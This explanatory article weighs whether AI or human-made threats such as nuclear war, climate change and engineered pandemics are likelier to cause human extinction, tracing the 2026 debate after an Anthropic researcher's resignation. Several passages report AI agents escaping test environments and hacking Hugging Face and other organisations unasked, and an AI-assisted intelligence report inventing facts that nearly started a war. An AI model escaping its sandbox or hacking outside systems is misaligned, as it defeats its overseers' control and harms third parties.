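# Would humans or AI be the more likely cause of human extinction? The arguments, the evidence and how the question is framed

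## Three questions in one, and how they reached the front pages

For decades some researchers have argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction, the death of every human being. A common reply is that humanity is its own greatest threat. The dispute reached a mass audience in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and warned that AI could soon kill everyone.

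People who ask whether humans or AI will finish us off may be asking any of three things:

1. Is AI likelier to end humanity than a danger that people create without it? The usual candidates for such a human-only threat are nuclear war, climate change and an engineered pandemic. A historian of the Cold War might put nuclear war well ahead of AI, and still believe that if AI ever did kill everyone, it would do so against the wishes of the people running it.

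2. If the danger does come from AI, would people be using it as a weapon, or would it be acting on its own? Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm. Loss of control means AI systems acting against human interests in ways that people can no longer correct. A public-health official might fear AI more than any bomb, and yet expect the end to come from a sect that uses a chatbot to design a virus.

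3. Who would be responsible if AI killed us? A lawyer might expect an AI system to do the killing after it had slipped all human control, and lay the whole blame on the directors of the company that built it.

The historian, the official and the lawyer in these examples are each being consistent. All three could say that humans are the real danger, and a listener would learn almost nothing about what any of them expects to happen.

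The official's virus is also hard to classify. Its makers need AI, so it counts as an AI threat when someone compares AI with nuclear war. But somebody has to want to release it, so it counts as a human threat when someone compares misuse with loss of control. Two people who agree on all the facts can therefore answer "humans or AI?" differently because they classify the virus differently.

The size of the disaster also needs to be specified. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity (many researchers draw the line at 10%) but leaves survivors. A war that killed four billion people would be the worst event in history, but it would still leave more people alive than there were in 1970. An existential risk is a risk of extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term prospects, for instance through a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A person's estimate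 of existential risk should be at least as high as their estimate of extinction risk, so quoting it as an extinction estimate can overstate the chance that everyone dies.

Warnings about AI often use the terms "misalignment" and "superintelligence". Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. It doesn't always lead to loss of control, because people may still be able to retrain the system or switch it off. They might not be able to do that with a superintelligence, an AI much better than humans at almost every intellectual task.

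### The 2023 statement

The best-known comparison of AI with older dangers is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released on 30 May 2023. The signatories held, in a single sentence, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ..." such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that no leader from Meta had signed. Several signatories were best known for their work on threats humans pose without AI, and signing did not mean they had stopped worrying about those threats. They included the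 climate scientist Alan Robock, the environmental writer Bill McKibben and Angela Kane, a former United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs.

The signatories put AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as something the world should work on, but they gave no probability or date, did not rank the three, and did not say whether the danger lay in misuse or loss of control. The Center went further in the headline of its press release, which described the risk of extinction from AI as "on Scale with Nuclear War". Its director, Dan Hendrycks, likened the moment to the years before the atomic bomb, when nuclear scientists were already discussing what they might be about to build. He counted malicious use among the immediate risks of AI and treated the threat that future AIs might pose to human existence separately.

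### Three years of warnings

Hinton had left Google that same month to speak freely, and put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists other departures that followed. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, writing that "the world is in peril". These were big stories within the industry, but none held the general public's attention for long.

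In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers (Rozen, Reuters). *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models had also escaped from their test environments and compromised at least three organisations. Also in July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) gives a higher count of more than 1,300.

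On Sunday 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a blog post about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build improved versions of themselves. He thought racing towards it was risky, and favoured both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules on every company.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on the social network X on Tuesday 8 September 2026. (Nolan dates the post to the Monday; Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, to the Wednesday.) Coxon was 27 and had worked on pretraining, the first long stage of building a language model, for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, saying they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought that staff at OpenAI had not grasped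 what was at stake, and that staff at Anthropic had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no competitor to be as careful.

His most frightening line reported other people's beliefs. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that senior researchers who sound measured in the press express fear in private. He gave no probability of his own in that passage, but he did take a side on whether AI is more dangerous than human-only threats. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted him: "No other human activity poses this level of danger." That wording ranks AI above the other dangers people create, but still classes it as a human activity.

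Coxon thought the two companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure around it, and that private companies should not decide by themselves whether to build such systems. He did not accuse either company of faking the work, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) pointed out. In response to the suspicion that his warning was a form of advertising, he said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation.

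The resignation might have received little attention, like the earlier ones, if current Anthropic employees had not commented on it. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, replied on X that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger also said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

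Hubinger's figure became the most quoted number of the episode. It is his estimate of the probability that all humans will die by about 2036, so it concerns extinction in the strict sense. It is his own judgement, not a company forecast. The Next Web pointed out that a subjective probability for an unprecedented event is not a measurement, and that many serious researchers put the figure far lower, some at effectively zero. Hubinger had already expressed a similar view in a 2022 talk, quoted by Newton, in which he guessed that a model would kill us if it thought it could.

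Two colleagues backed the account. Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called it "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps within a few years, and that more senior employees were more concerned. Marks's phrase is broader than Hubinger's, so the two can't be combined as estimates of the same event. Hubinger and Marks were both thinking chiefly of loss of control. Hubinger moved directly from the risk to the lack of a plan for alignment, and Marks cited models that had hacked their way into real companies "even though no one asked them to do this".

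All this is good evidence of what some people at Anthropic believe, but much weaker evidence that they are right. They published no new data with the posts, and the Axios journalists who urged readers to take the warnings seriously also called them "impossible to validate or appraise".

### How far the warning travelled

By Newton's count, Coxon's post had drawn 159 million views by 10 September and Hubinger's reply another 41 million. X counts repeat viewings, so the number of people was smaller. Earlier warnings drew far fewer views. Lichtenberg gives 6.1 million for Leike's post in 2024 and roughly one million for Sharma's over its first two days.

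Lichtenberg attributes the spread of Coxon's warning to existing public anger about data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on. Kahn (2026), in *Push for AI regulation mounts*, gives more weight to the Hugging Face hack and to people's own experience of AI agents, and adds that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Lichtenberg also describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. This can happen as easily with a true claim as with a false one. The view count is therefore little evidence of whether Coxon was right, and no reason to believe him over Sharma or Hinton, who had said much the same to fewer people.

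Columnists wrote about the story at once. Newton, who had followed such resignations for years, admitted that the post made little impression on him at first. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport objected to a company's own staff talking this way. A reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that the public had received another doomsday post and no idea what to do next. The newsletter Interconnects attributed the post's spread largely to the fact that "fear sells". Other writers replied in the newspapers that the danger came from the people who build and use AI.

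### The political response

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" and said he was working on a bill with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would forbid companies to develop superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. Representative Ted Lieu, who had signed the 2023 statement, pressed for a bill requiring developers to build in a "kill switch" that a human could operate. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to OpenAI demanding details of the Hugging Face hack.

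Senior politicians and officials showed less urgency. Solender found no sign that House Republican leaders considered the matter pressing, and the House had only four sitting days left before the November elections. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. A Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

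Abroad, a former British Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged governments to put "cast-iron guarantees" of AI safety in place "before it is too late".

On Friday 11 September Altman said in an interview that OpenAI favoured an industry-wide slowdown, coordinated with its rivals, and hinted that talks had begun. Amodei then published a post calling for a coordinated slowdown or pause among the leading developers in democratic countries, though he thought some forms of cooperation would need an antitrust exemption. He also promised to station independent evaluators permanently at Anthropic's offices. Kahn reported on 15 September that President Trump had resisted the calls for a slowdown and lashed out at Anthropic.

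The argument then moved to city government. Coxon was due to testify before the New York City Council on 5 October, at the same hearing as representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Three of the four companies had agreed to come only after the Council Speaker, Julie Menin, warned that she might subpoena them. The bills before the Council were more modest than a ban on superintelligence. One would give whistleblowers a share of the fines their reports brought in, another would let people harmed by AI systems sue the developers in some circumstances, and a third would require outside checks on some systems before anyone could deploy them in the city.

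On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety released a new statement, this time about the risks that Anthropic was taking. More than 1,000 people signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). Anthropic's chief executive had signed the Center's one-sentence statement in 2023. The day after the new statement came out, Anthropic sold its shares to the public, raising more than $81 billion in the largest such sale on record.

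## The view that humanity will destroy itself without AI

People who think humanity will destroy itself without any help from AI argue that a ranking of the dangers should start with those that already exist. The superintelligent systems that Coxon and Hubinger fear do not exist yet, so these people usually begin with nuclear weapons. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh's review of the academic literature, puts the world's stock at about 12,500 warheads, with some 5,900 in Russia and 5,200 in the United States. The planet has also warmed by 1.3°C since pre-industrial times, and scientists now consider some overshoot of the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C target inevitable, according to nuclear-news' *Cryosphere faces permanent damage when world overshoots 1.5C, scientists warn* (2026).

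### Near misses and a long record

People have also come close to using the weapons. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped small signalling charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer aboard, recalled that the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on the boat, is usually credited with calming him down.

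Twenty-one years later, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system showed five American missiles approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reasoned that a real attack would not begin with only five missiles, and told them it was a false alarm. The system had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile launches.

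War might not have followed even if either man had acted differently. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and historians disagree over how near the submarine's captain came to firing. Still, both times a great deal depended on one officer's judgement, and the nuclear powers have run the same kind of risk every day since. The near misses are good evidence that a nuclear war could start by mistake, but they are not evidence about whether anyone would survive it.

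Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies at the University of Cambridge, draws on a much longer record. His book *Goliath's Curse* covers the rise and fall of more than 400 societies over 5,000 years. He told Carrington (2025), in *‘Self-termination is most likely’*, that nobody can put a date on doomsday, but he thinks the present path will most likely end in self-termination. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), he described how societies collapse. Settlements start out fairly equal, but power attracts more power, so wealth and control gather in fewer hands. Once a society has become very unequal, it often grows unstable and begins to collapse.

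In the abstract of his University of Notre Dame talk *Goliath's Curse* (NDIAS, 2023), Kemp said that past collapses had usually been good for most people but that this would change. One reason to expect a change is that modern cities depend on supply chains that did not exist in the ancient world. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, has argued that cities would quickly become uninhabitable if food and power stopped arriving.

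The historical record supports Kemp much better on collapse than on extinction. Hundreds of societies have collapsed, but people survived every time. "Self-termination" can mean the end of a civilisation or the end of the species, and the 5,000 years contain examples only of the first. Kemp blames concentrated power rather than human nature, and he told Carrington that he was pessimistic about the future but "optimistic about people". ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that some scholars similarly object to treating "humanity" as a single culprit, because a small number of countries built the arsenals and produced a disproportionate share of the environmental damage.

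The Australian science writer Julian Cribb has long argued that the great threats worsen one another and that governments must deal with them together. In *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, Cribb (2026) found support for this view in the October 2026 findings of the Lancet Commission on 21st-century global threats to health. As he summarised them, nuclear war or the malicious use of AI could wipe out humanity before 2100, and climate breakdown could do so in later centuries.

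The Commission's 37 experts in health, economics, security and technology compared 17 threats across 204 countries and territories for the years 2025 to 2100, as Benton (2026) reported in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, described the work as a three-year effort. The Commission's findings only partly support the view that humanity will destroy itself without AI. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, wrote that the experts saw "extinction potential" in two threats, which were nuclear war and people using AI. The Commission counted AI-assisted biological weapons as part of the second.

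The ranking is also hard to read as a forecast of extinction because the Commission measured each threat in disability-adjusted life years, which add the years people lose by dying early to the years they spend in ill health. A war that killed half the world would score very high on that scale even if it had no chance of killing the rest.

### Nuclear war

The blast, heat and radiation of a nuclear war would kill people near the targets, but in the worst estimates most of the victims would starve, many of them in countries that were not bombed.

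Nuclear explosions start fires. If a city holds enough fuel and the weather allows, the fires can merge into a firestorm, whose column of hot air carries soot upwards. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years. There it spreads around the world and blocks sunlight, so the land cools, rainfall drops and harvests fail. Scientists in the early 1980s named this effect nuclear winter.

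ÓhÉigeartaigh cites modelling in which a nuclear war between India and Pakistan kills more than two billion people, and one between Russia and the United States kills more than five billion. In the larger war, 4,400 warheads kill 360 million people directly and send 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. The air over the world's farmland cools by almost 15°C at the worst point. (At the depth of the last ice age, the world as a whole was about 5°C cooler than it is now.) More than five billion people have run out of food by the end of the second year, and three or four years after the war the main crops yield about 90% fewer calories than before.

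If India and Pakistan fought a war with 100 nuclear weapons about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, some 255 million people would go without food. With 500 weapons, each several times more powerful, the number would rise to 2.5 billion.

These figures depend on assumptions that could make the estimated toll too high or too low. The modellers assumed that countries would stop trading food, and they did not account for people eating substitutes such as seaweed, mushrooms or protein grown from bacteria. Better cooperation or quicker invention would therefore save lives. But the modellers also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination of farmland and the effect of extra ultraviolet light on crops, all of which could raise the toll. The ultraviolet light may matter even after a small war. Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the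 ozone layer*, reported simulations in which a war in the tropics damaged the ozone layer as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia.

Brian Toon is an atmospheric scientist who has studied nuclear winter for decades. The abstract of his October lecture at Stanford University, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), gives rough estimates of the deaths a nuclear war could cause. Explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout. Environmental change and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many as the explosions, "approaching the population of the planet". Toon points to the asteroid that struck 66 million years ago, which had similar but more extreme effects on the atmosphere and killed off about 75% of known species.

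Other scientists doubt that so much soot would get so high. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a rival team, led by Jon Reisner, whose simulations produced less soot, spread it less widely and so gave milder results. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, traced the dispute back to the 1980s and found that scientists have mostly divided by employer. Those at universities and civilian agencies have tended to predict severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have tended to play it down. Ross thinks the weapons laboratories have an interest in the answer, because a country cannot credibly threaten a first strike that would starve its own people. He grants that the civilian researchers have had political aims too, and that many of the uncertainties are real.

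The National Academies produced *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) after the US Congress asked for an independent review. The committee, which did no modelling of its own and endorsed neither camp, traced the chain from the choice of targets to the food supply and concluded that uncertainty builds up at every step. For instance, researchers know little about how much of a modern city would burn, and past city fires may be a poor guide because building materials have changed. The committee noted that many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than exist today, and that some assumed a country would fire its whole arsenal when half is more likely. Its own example of a large war uses 2,000 warheads, less than half the number behind the estimate of five billion deaths.

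An employer's interests are not evidence of how far smoke rises. Measurements might settle the question, but according to Toon's abstract, nobody has yet measured the smoke from burning buildings in the way the models require. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

Even if the most pessimistic models are right, well over a billion people would still have enough to eat two years after the war. Australia would fare best, because its wheat harvest holds steady or improves in the simulations, and New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. Fish catches fall less than harvests on land. The cooling is worst in the first few years and lasts about a decade. For nobody to survive, the soot would have to be thicker or last longer than in these simulations, and farming and fishing would have to fail in the far south too, or something else would have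 to kill the survivors of the famine. ÓhÉigeartaigh judged that a nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction directly, but that it would badly weaken the world's ability to deal with any other threat.

### Climate change

Climate change kills more slowly and by more routes. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) is the most prominent attempt to trace how far those routes could lead. The eleven researchers, most of them specialists in climate or the Earth's systems, complained that scientists had neglected higher temperatures and concentrated on warming of 1.5°C or 2°C, partly because governments had agreed on those targets and partly because climate scientists are wary of sounding alarmist.

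When Kemp and colleagues wrote, the world was on course to warm by between 2.1°C and 3.9°C by 2100. It could get hotter than that even if emissions followed the expected path. The best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air warms the planet by 3°C, but they cited an 18% chance that the true figure is above 4.5°C. Thawing permafrost and burning forests could add more greenhouse gases. They also mentioned a simulation in which low clouds over the oceans break up, adding about 8°C. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, this happens at a carbon dioxide level of 1,300 parts per million, roughly three times today's, and the scientists who ran the simulation stressed how uncertain it was.

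Kemp and colleagues expected most of the deaths to come from hunger, extreme weather, war and the diseases that insects carry. They gave the example of maize, 87% of which is grown in four regions. In any one year, the chance that those regions lose more than 10% of their crop is 7% at 2°C of warming and 86% at 4°C. Heat would also make some places very hard to live in. About 30 million people now live where the average annual temperature is above 29°C, and that number could reach two billion by 2070 with fairly high emissions and population growth. Many of them would live in countries that are already unstable, and some in countries with nuclear weapons.

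A bad harvest in several regions at once could become a global catastrophe through politics and trade. Prices rise, governments ban exports, poor countries go hungry, and people flee or fight. Kemp and colleagues compared this with the financial crisis of 2007–2008, in which failures in one part of the system set off failures in others. They expected a collapse to begin in particular regions and spread.

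*Climate Endgame* sets out a research programme and does not estimate how many people would die, though people have sometimes cited it as evidence that climate change will kill everyone. It defines an "extinction threat" as "a plausible and significant contributor to total extinction risk". Climate change could meet that definition by making nuclear war more likely, even if it could not kill everyone by itself.

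Warming alone could cause extinction only if heat or failed harvests made even the coolest land uninhabitable, and did so too quickly for people to move, change their crops or shelter indoors. Kemp and colleagues cite the science writer Mark Lynas, who concluded that a rise of 6°C would threaten the survival of the species, but they do not describe how the last survivors would die. ÓhÉigeartaigh found no such account elsewhere. He reports that the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill both considered the direct risk of extinction very low. He also notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, had narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, which made the most extreme outcomes look less probable.

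Other environmental damage, such as soil erosion, pollution and the loss of species, could also make societies poorer and more fragile, but ÓhÉigeartaigh considered a direct link to extinction implausible. He cited a literature survey by Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza, who thought civilisation would survive unless roughly 90% of biodiversity disappeared.

### Engineered pandemics

Disease has come closer than war to wiping out whole peoples. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Yet he knew of no credible work describing a plausible way for a natural pandemic to be the main cause of human extinction. The disease would have to reach almost everyone on Earth and kill or sterilise nearly all of them.

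People might be able to make something worse. An international treaty bans biological weapons, but major powers have run large programmes to develop them, and some country may be running one in secret now. Progress in biology, which AI may speed up, is also making the work cheaper and less dependent on rare skills, so a small group might one day do what once took a state. Whoever makes such a weapon could also release it by accident.

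Few groups would want to kill everyone, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo hoped to wipe out all of humanity except its own few thousand members. It tried to turn anthrax into a weapon and, in the 1990s, carried out deadly attacks with a nerve agent. The cult is evidence that such a motive exists, but its attacks were local and its methods fell far short of what killing billions would require.

ÓhÉigeartaigh describes two ways an outbreak could become a global disaster after a release. The disease might spread so fast that too few people remained at work to supply food, water and power or to keep order, and many people who had never caught it would then die. Or it might spread quietly, so that most of the world had caught it before anyone understood the danger. Both scenarios were proposed as routes to the collapse of civilisation, which is less severe than extinction.

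Killing everyone would be harder, because people change their behaviour once they see others dying. They close borders, stay at home and look for treatments. Some live on remote islands or work for months at polar stations, and a few may be immune. To cause extinction, an engineered disease would have to overcome all these obstacles and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children.

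Isolation might offer less protection against "mirror" bacteria, synthetic organisms that immune systems might fail to fight off. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research towards making them, fearing that they could infect animals and plants as well as people and spread through the environment. A community that had shut itself away from other humans would then still be in danger. Nobody has made such an organism, and the researchers best placed to try were among those who called for the halt.

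Published judgements of the extinction risk from engineered pandemics differ widely. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie called the chance "extremely low", though they did not rule it out. Ord has given a much higher figure, which other scholars have criticised. These writers had read much the same evidence, so it is probably too thin to settle their disagreement.

### Would anyone survive?

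The main objection to this view is that all three threats could kill billions of people and still leave survivors. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed virtually everybody, in all the environments where humans live, and left any remaining people unable to support themselves or reproduce. People now live in deserts, on mountains, in the Arctic and on thousands of islands. A disaster that killed 99.9% of humanity would leave about eight million people, roughly as many as lived on Earth when farming began.

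Past natural disasters offer some support for the objection. Scientists once thought that the eruption of the Toba supervolcano 74,000 years ago had nearly wiped out our species, but ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that newer evidence makes this unlikely. The people who lived through it had no stored grain, medicine or science. Some researchers think that a few human populations would survive another asteroid as large as the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs. If they are right, Toon's comparison is a much weaker argument about extinction, since he describes the asteroid's effects as more extreme than those of a nuclear war. Others, including Ord, believe such an impact could well kill everyone.

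People who expect humanity to destroy itself reply that disasters do not come one at a time. Some mass extinctions had several causes acting together. The asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs hit a world already under strain from huge volcanic eruptions, and at the end of the Permian, about 250 million years ago, warming, acid seas and a loss of oxygen in the oceans reinforced one another. In human affairs, one disaster can cause the next. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, commissioned a paper on this from Nick Ritchie, a professor of international security. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* argues that even a "limited" nuclear exchange could sharply raise food prices and bring down water and power systems far from the explosions, just when governments were least able to cope.

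How the disasters combine matters more than how many there are. If three struck one after another, and each killed nine out of ten of the people still alive, about eight million people would remain. For humanity to die out, the earlier disasters would have to make the later ones deadlier. They could, because a starving population resists disease badly and a country without working laboratories cannot produce a vaccine. But they could also make the later ones less deadly. A pandemic would spread more slowly if aeroplanes had stopped flying, and the people who had survived two disasters would tend to be those in the most sheltered places.

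A longer version of the reply is that survivors might never rebuild, and their small, scattered population could then die out from something that a rich world would have survived. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a nuclear war that does so much damage that survivors could not organise a mission to deflect an asteroid. Kemp and colleagues use the term "latent risk" for harm that people can manage in good times but not after a catastrophe. For example, a wealthy society might cope with a hotter climate that could kill refugees trying to grow food by hand.

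This version is harder to refute, partly because it requires only a long decline and some bad luck, not a single event that kills everyone. But it is also a different claim. If a few million people lived on for ten thousand years without rebuilding, humanity would have suffered an existential catastrophe but not extinction. If an asteroid then killed them, the war would have been only part of the cause. Nobody has a good way to estimate how likely any of this is. Past societies did recover, or others took their place, but none had to do it after a nuclear winter, and all had neighbours whom the collapse had not reached.

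ÓhÉigeartaigh takes the reply seriously. He thinks that disease, for example, is more likely to contribute to extinction alongside other causes than to cause it alone. But he calls extinction "a very high bar, even for multiple of these threats in combination". He thinks there is a strong case for preventing nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage because of the deaths they would cause whether or not humanity went extinct, but says it is unclear how plausible they are as causes of extinction.

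He also suggests that the greatest direct risk of extinction may come from technologies that nobody has developed yet. If so, existing arsenals are not the greatest direct risk. Nuclear weapons are ready to use and might kill a great many people, but that does not mean they could kill everyone. Among the threats that people could create without AI, a future engineered organism fits his description best.

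## The view that the danger is people using AI, not AI itself

AI is one of the technologies that might one day be able to cause human extinction, which today's arsenals probably could not. Many people accept this and still say that humans are the threat. They expect the harm to come from what people do with AI, or carelessly let it do, and think a machine turning on humanity by itself is far-fetched or at least a long way off.

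Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) gave an early statement of this view in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, which appeared on 30 May 2023, the day the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence warning. They objected that the phrase "risks from AI" suggests a machine acting alone and leaves out people who use AI negligently, recklessly or maliciously. They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help was far more likely to do whatever harm a rogue AI might do, and to do it much earlier.

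They did not deny that some future AI might go rogue, but they doubted that most of the signatories expected it soon. They reasoned that anyone who thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone ought to be shutting down data centres. That inference was reasonable in 2023, but it is weaker now that Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10% and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a slowdown.

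The philosopher Michael Huemer defended the view in the journal *AI & Society* in 2025, and in the autumn of 2026 it became a common answer to Coxon and Hubinger. The technology journalist Carl Franzen (2026) gave this answer in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. He wrote that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that he was much more worried about people using AI to "oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". "It's the humans, not the machines, you should be worried about," wrote the Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik (2026) in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*.

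### Malice, negligence and power

These writers have different human failings in mind, and some of the failings are much likelier than others to end in extinction.

The most familiar concern is that someone who wants to kill a great many people could use AI to help design the weapon. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 demonstration in which researchers had an AI system built to find medicines look for poisons instead. It produced thousands of possible chemical weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than any known. Making a weapon from one of these molecules would still take much more work, and chemical weapons kill only the people they reach. Most of the worry is about biology, because germs can spread by themselves. Language models can explain expert knowledge to beginners, and custom-made genes are getting cheaper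 to order.

People can cause a disaster through negligence, without wanting one. In September 2026 CNN reported that an AI-assisted intelligence report had wrongly identified a Chinese ship as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The AI had made the information up. According to *The Real Danger Of AI* (Johnstone, 2026), American military planes were already in the air, preparing to attack the ship, when human intelligence staff caught the error. A source told CNN that the incident "almost started a war".

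An attack can also involve both malice and negligence. On 6 July 2026 Russian forces attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with drones that their operators could not control after launch. AI software guided the drones towards fuel canisters near a petrol station. One drone went off course and exploded beside three civilians running for shelter, killing all three. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, calls it the first reported case of a lethal autonomous weapon being used against civilians. The people who launched the drones meant to cause destruction, but they were not targeting the three civilians. Moffett still thinks treating every fuel canister as a target was probably a war crime.

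Other writers are most afraid that AI will make powerful people more powerful. Lazar and colleagues argued that, historically, the greatest risks from technology had come from those who controlled it and used it to gain power and wealth. They pointed out that the industry leaders who signed the 2023 statement were in the best position to do this, and that the regulations those leaders wanted would strengthen their position. Johnstone expects "the same oligarchs and empire managers as usual" to commit the same abuses with better tools.

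Concentrated power is a serious danger but an unlikely cause of extinction, because a tyrant needs people to rule over, or at least intends to stay alive.

Malice would lead to extinction only if somebody wanted to kill everyone, or wanted to kill so many people that a germ released for the purpose would end up killing everyone. Negligence requires no such intent, but a nuclear war set off by a false report would be no deadlier than one started deliberately, and simulations of such wars leave survivors. For carelessness to kill everyone, people would have to be careless with something deadlier than the present nuclear arsenals, such as an engineered organism or an AI system capable of killing everyone once people had lost control of it. In the AI case, the negligence and the loss of control would be parts of the same disaster.

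### The argument in five steps

Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, noticed that critics of the extinction warnings mostly made their case in interviews and opinion pieces, without setting out their full reasoning. They collected such remarks and reconstructed the reasoning, which they call the argument from human frailty. They do not attribute the whole argument to any one person.

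By frailty they mean the ordinary limits of human beings. People know too little, reason badly and forget things. They can be selfish or reckless, and organisations have failings of their own. Frailty can affect the design of an AI system, its use or its regulation, so the term covers an engineer who doesn't check the training data as well as a terrorist. In slightly simplified wording, the argument runs:

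1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only if human frailty plays a part.
2. If so, people can reduce the threat by reducing the frailties involved.
3. Therefore people can reduce the threat in that way.
4. There are good reasons to reduce those frailties even if AI could never kill everyone.
5. If steps 3 and 4 are right, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

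The conclusion is that there is little need to devote significant resources to such scenarios.

Few people would dispute step 4, since careless engineering and weak regulation already do plenty of harm. The argument depends mainly on step 5, which moves from a claim about where the danger comes from to a claim about what people can safely neglect. Swoboda and colleagues reply that preventing the relevant failings may require studying the worst scenarios. For example, a company that wants to know which shortcuts in training are dangerous has to ask what the finished system might do. They add that society can work on both problems at once, and that anyone who thinks this would take too many resources needs to show it.

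They also question step 1. It's hard to say whose frailty caused the trouble if several research groups work separately, each with reasonable care, and their results turn out to be dangerous in combination, or if AI systems do part of the research themselves. A defender of the step could answer that the groups should have talked to one another, or that handing research to machines without proper checks is a human failing.

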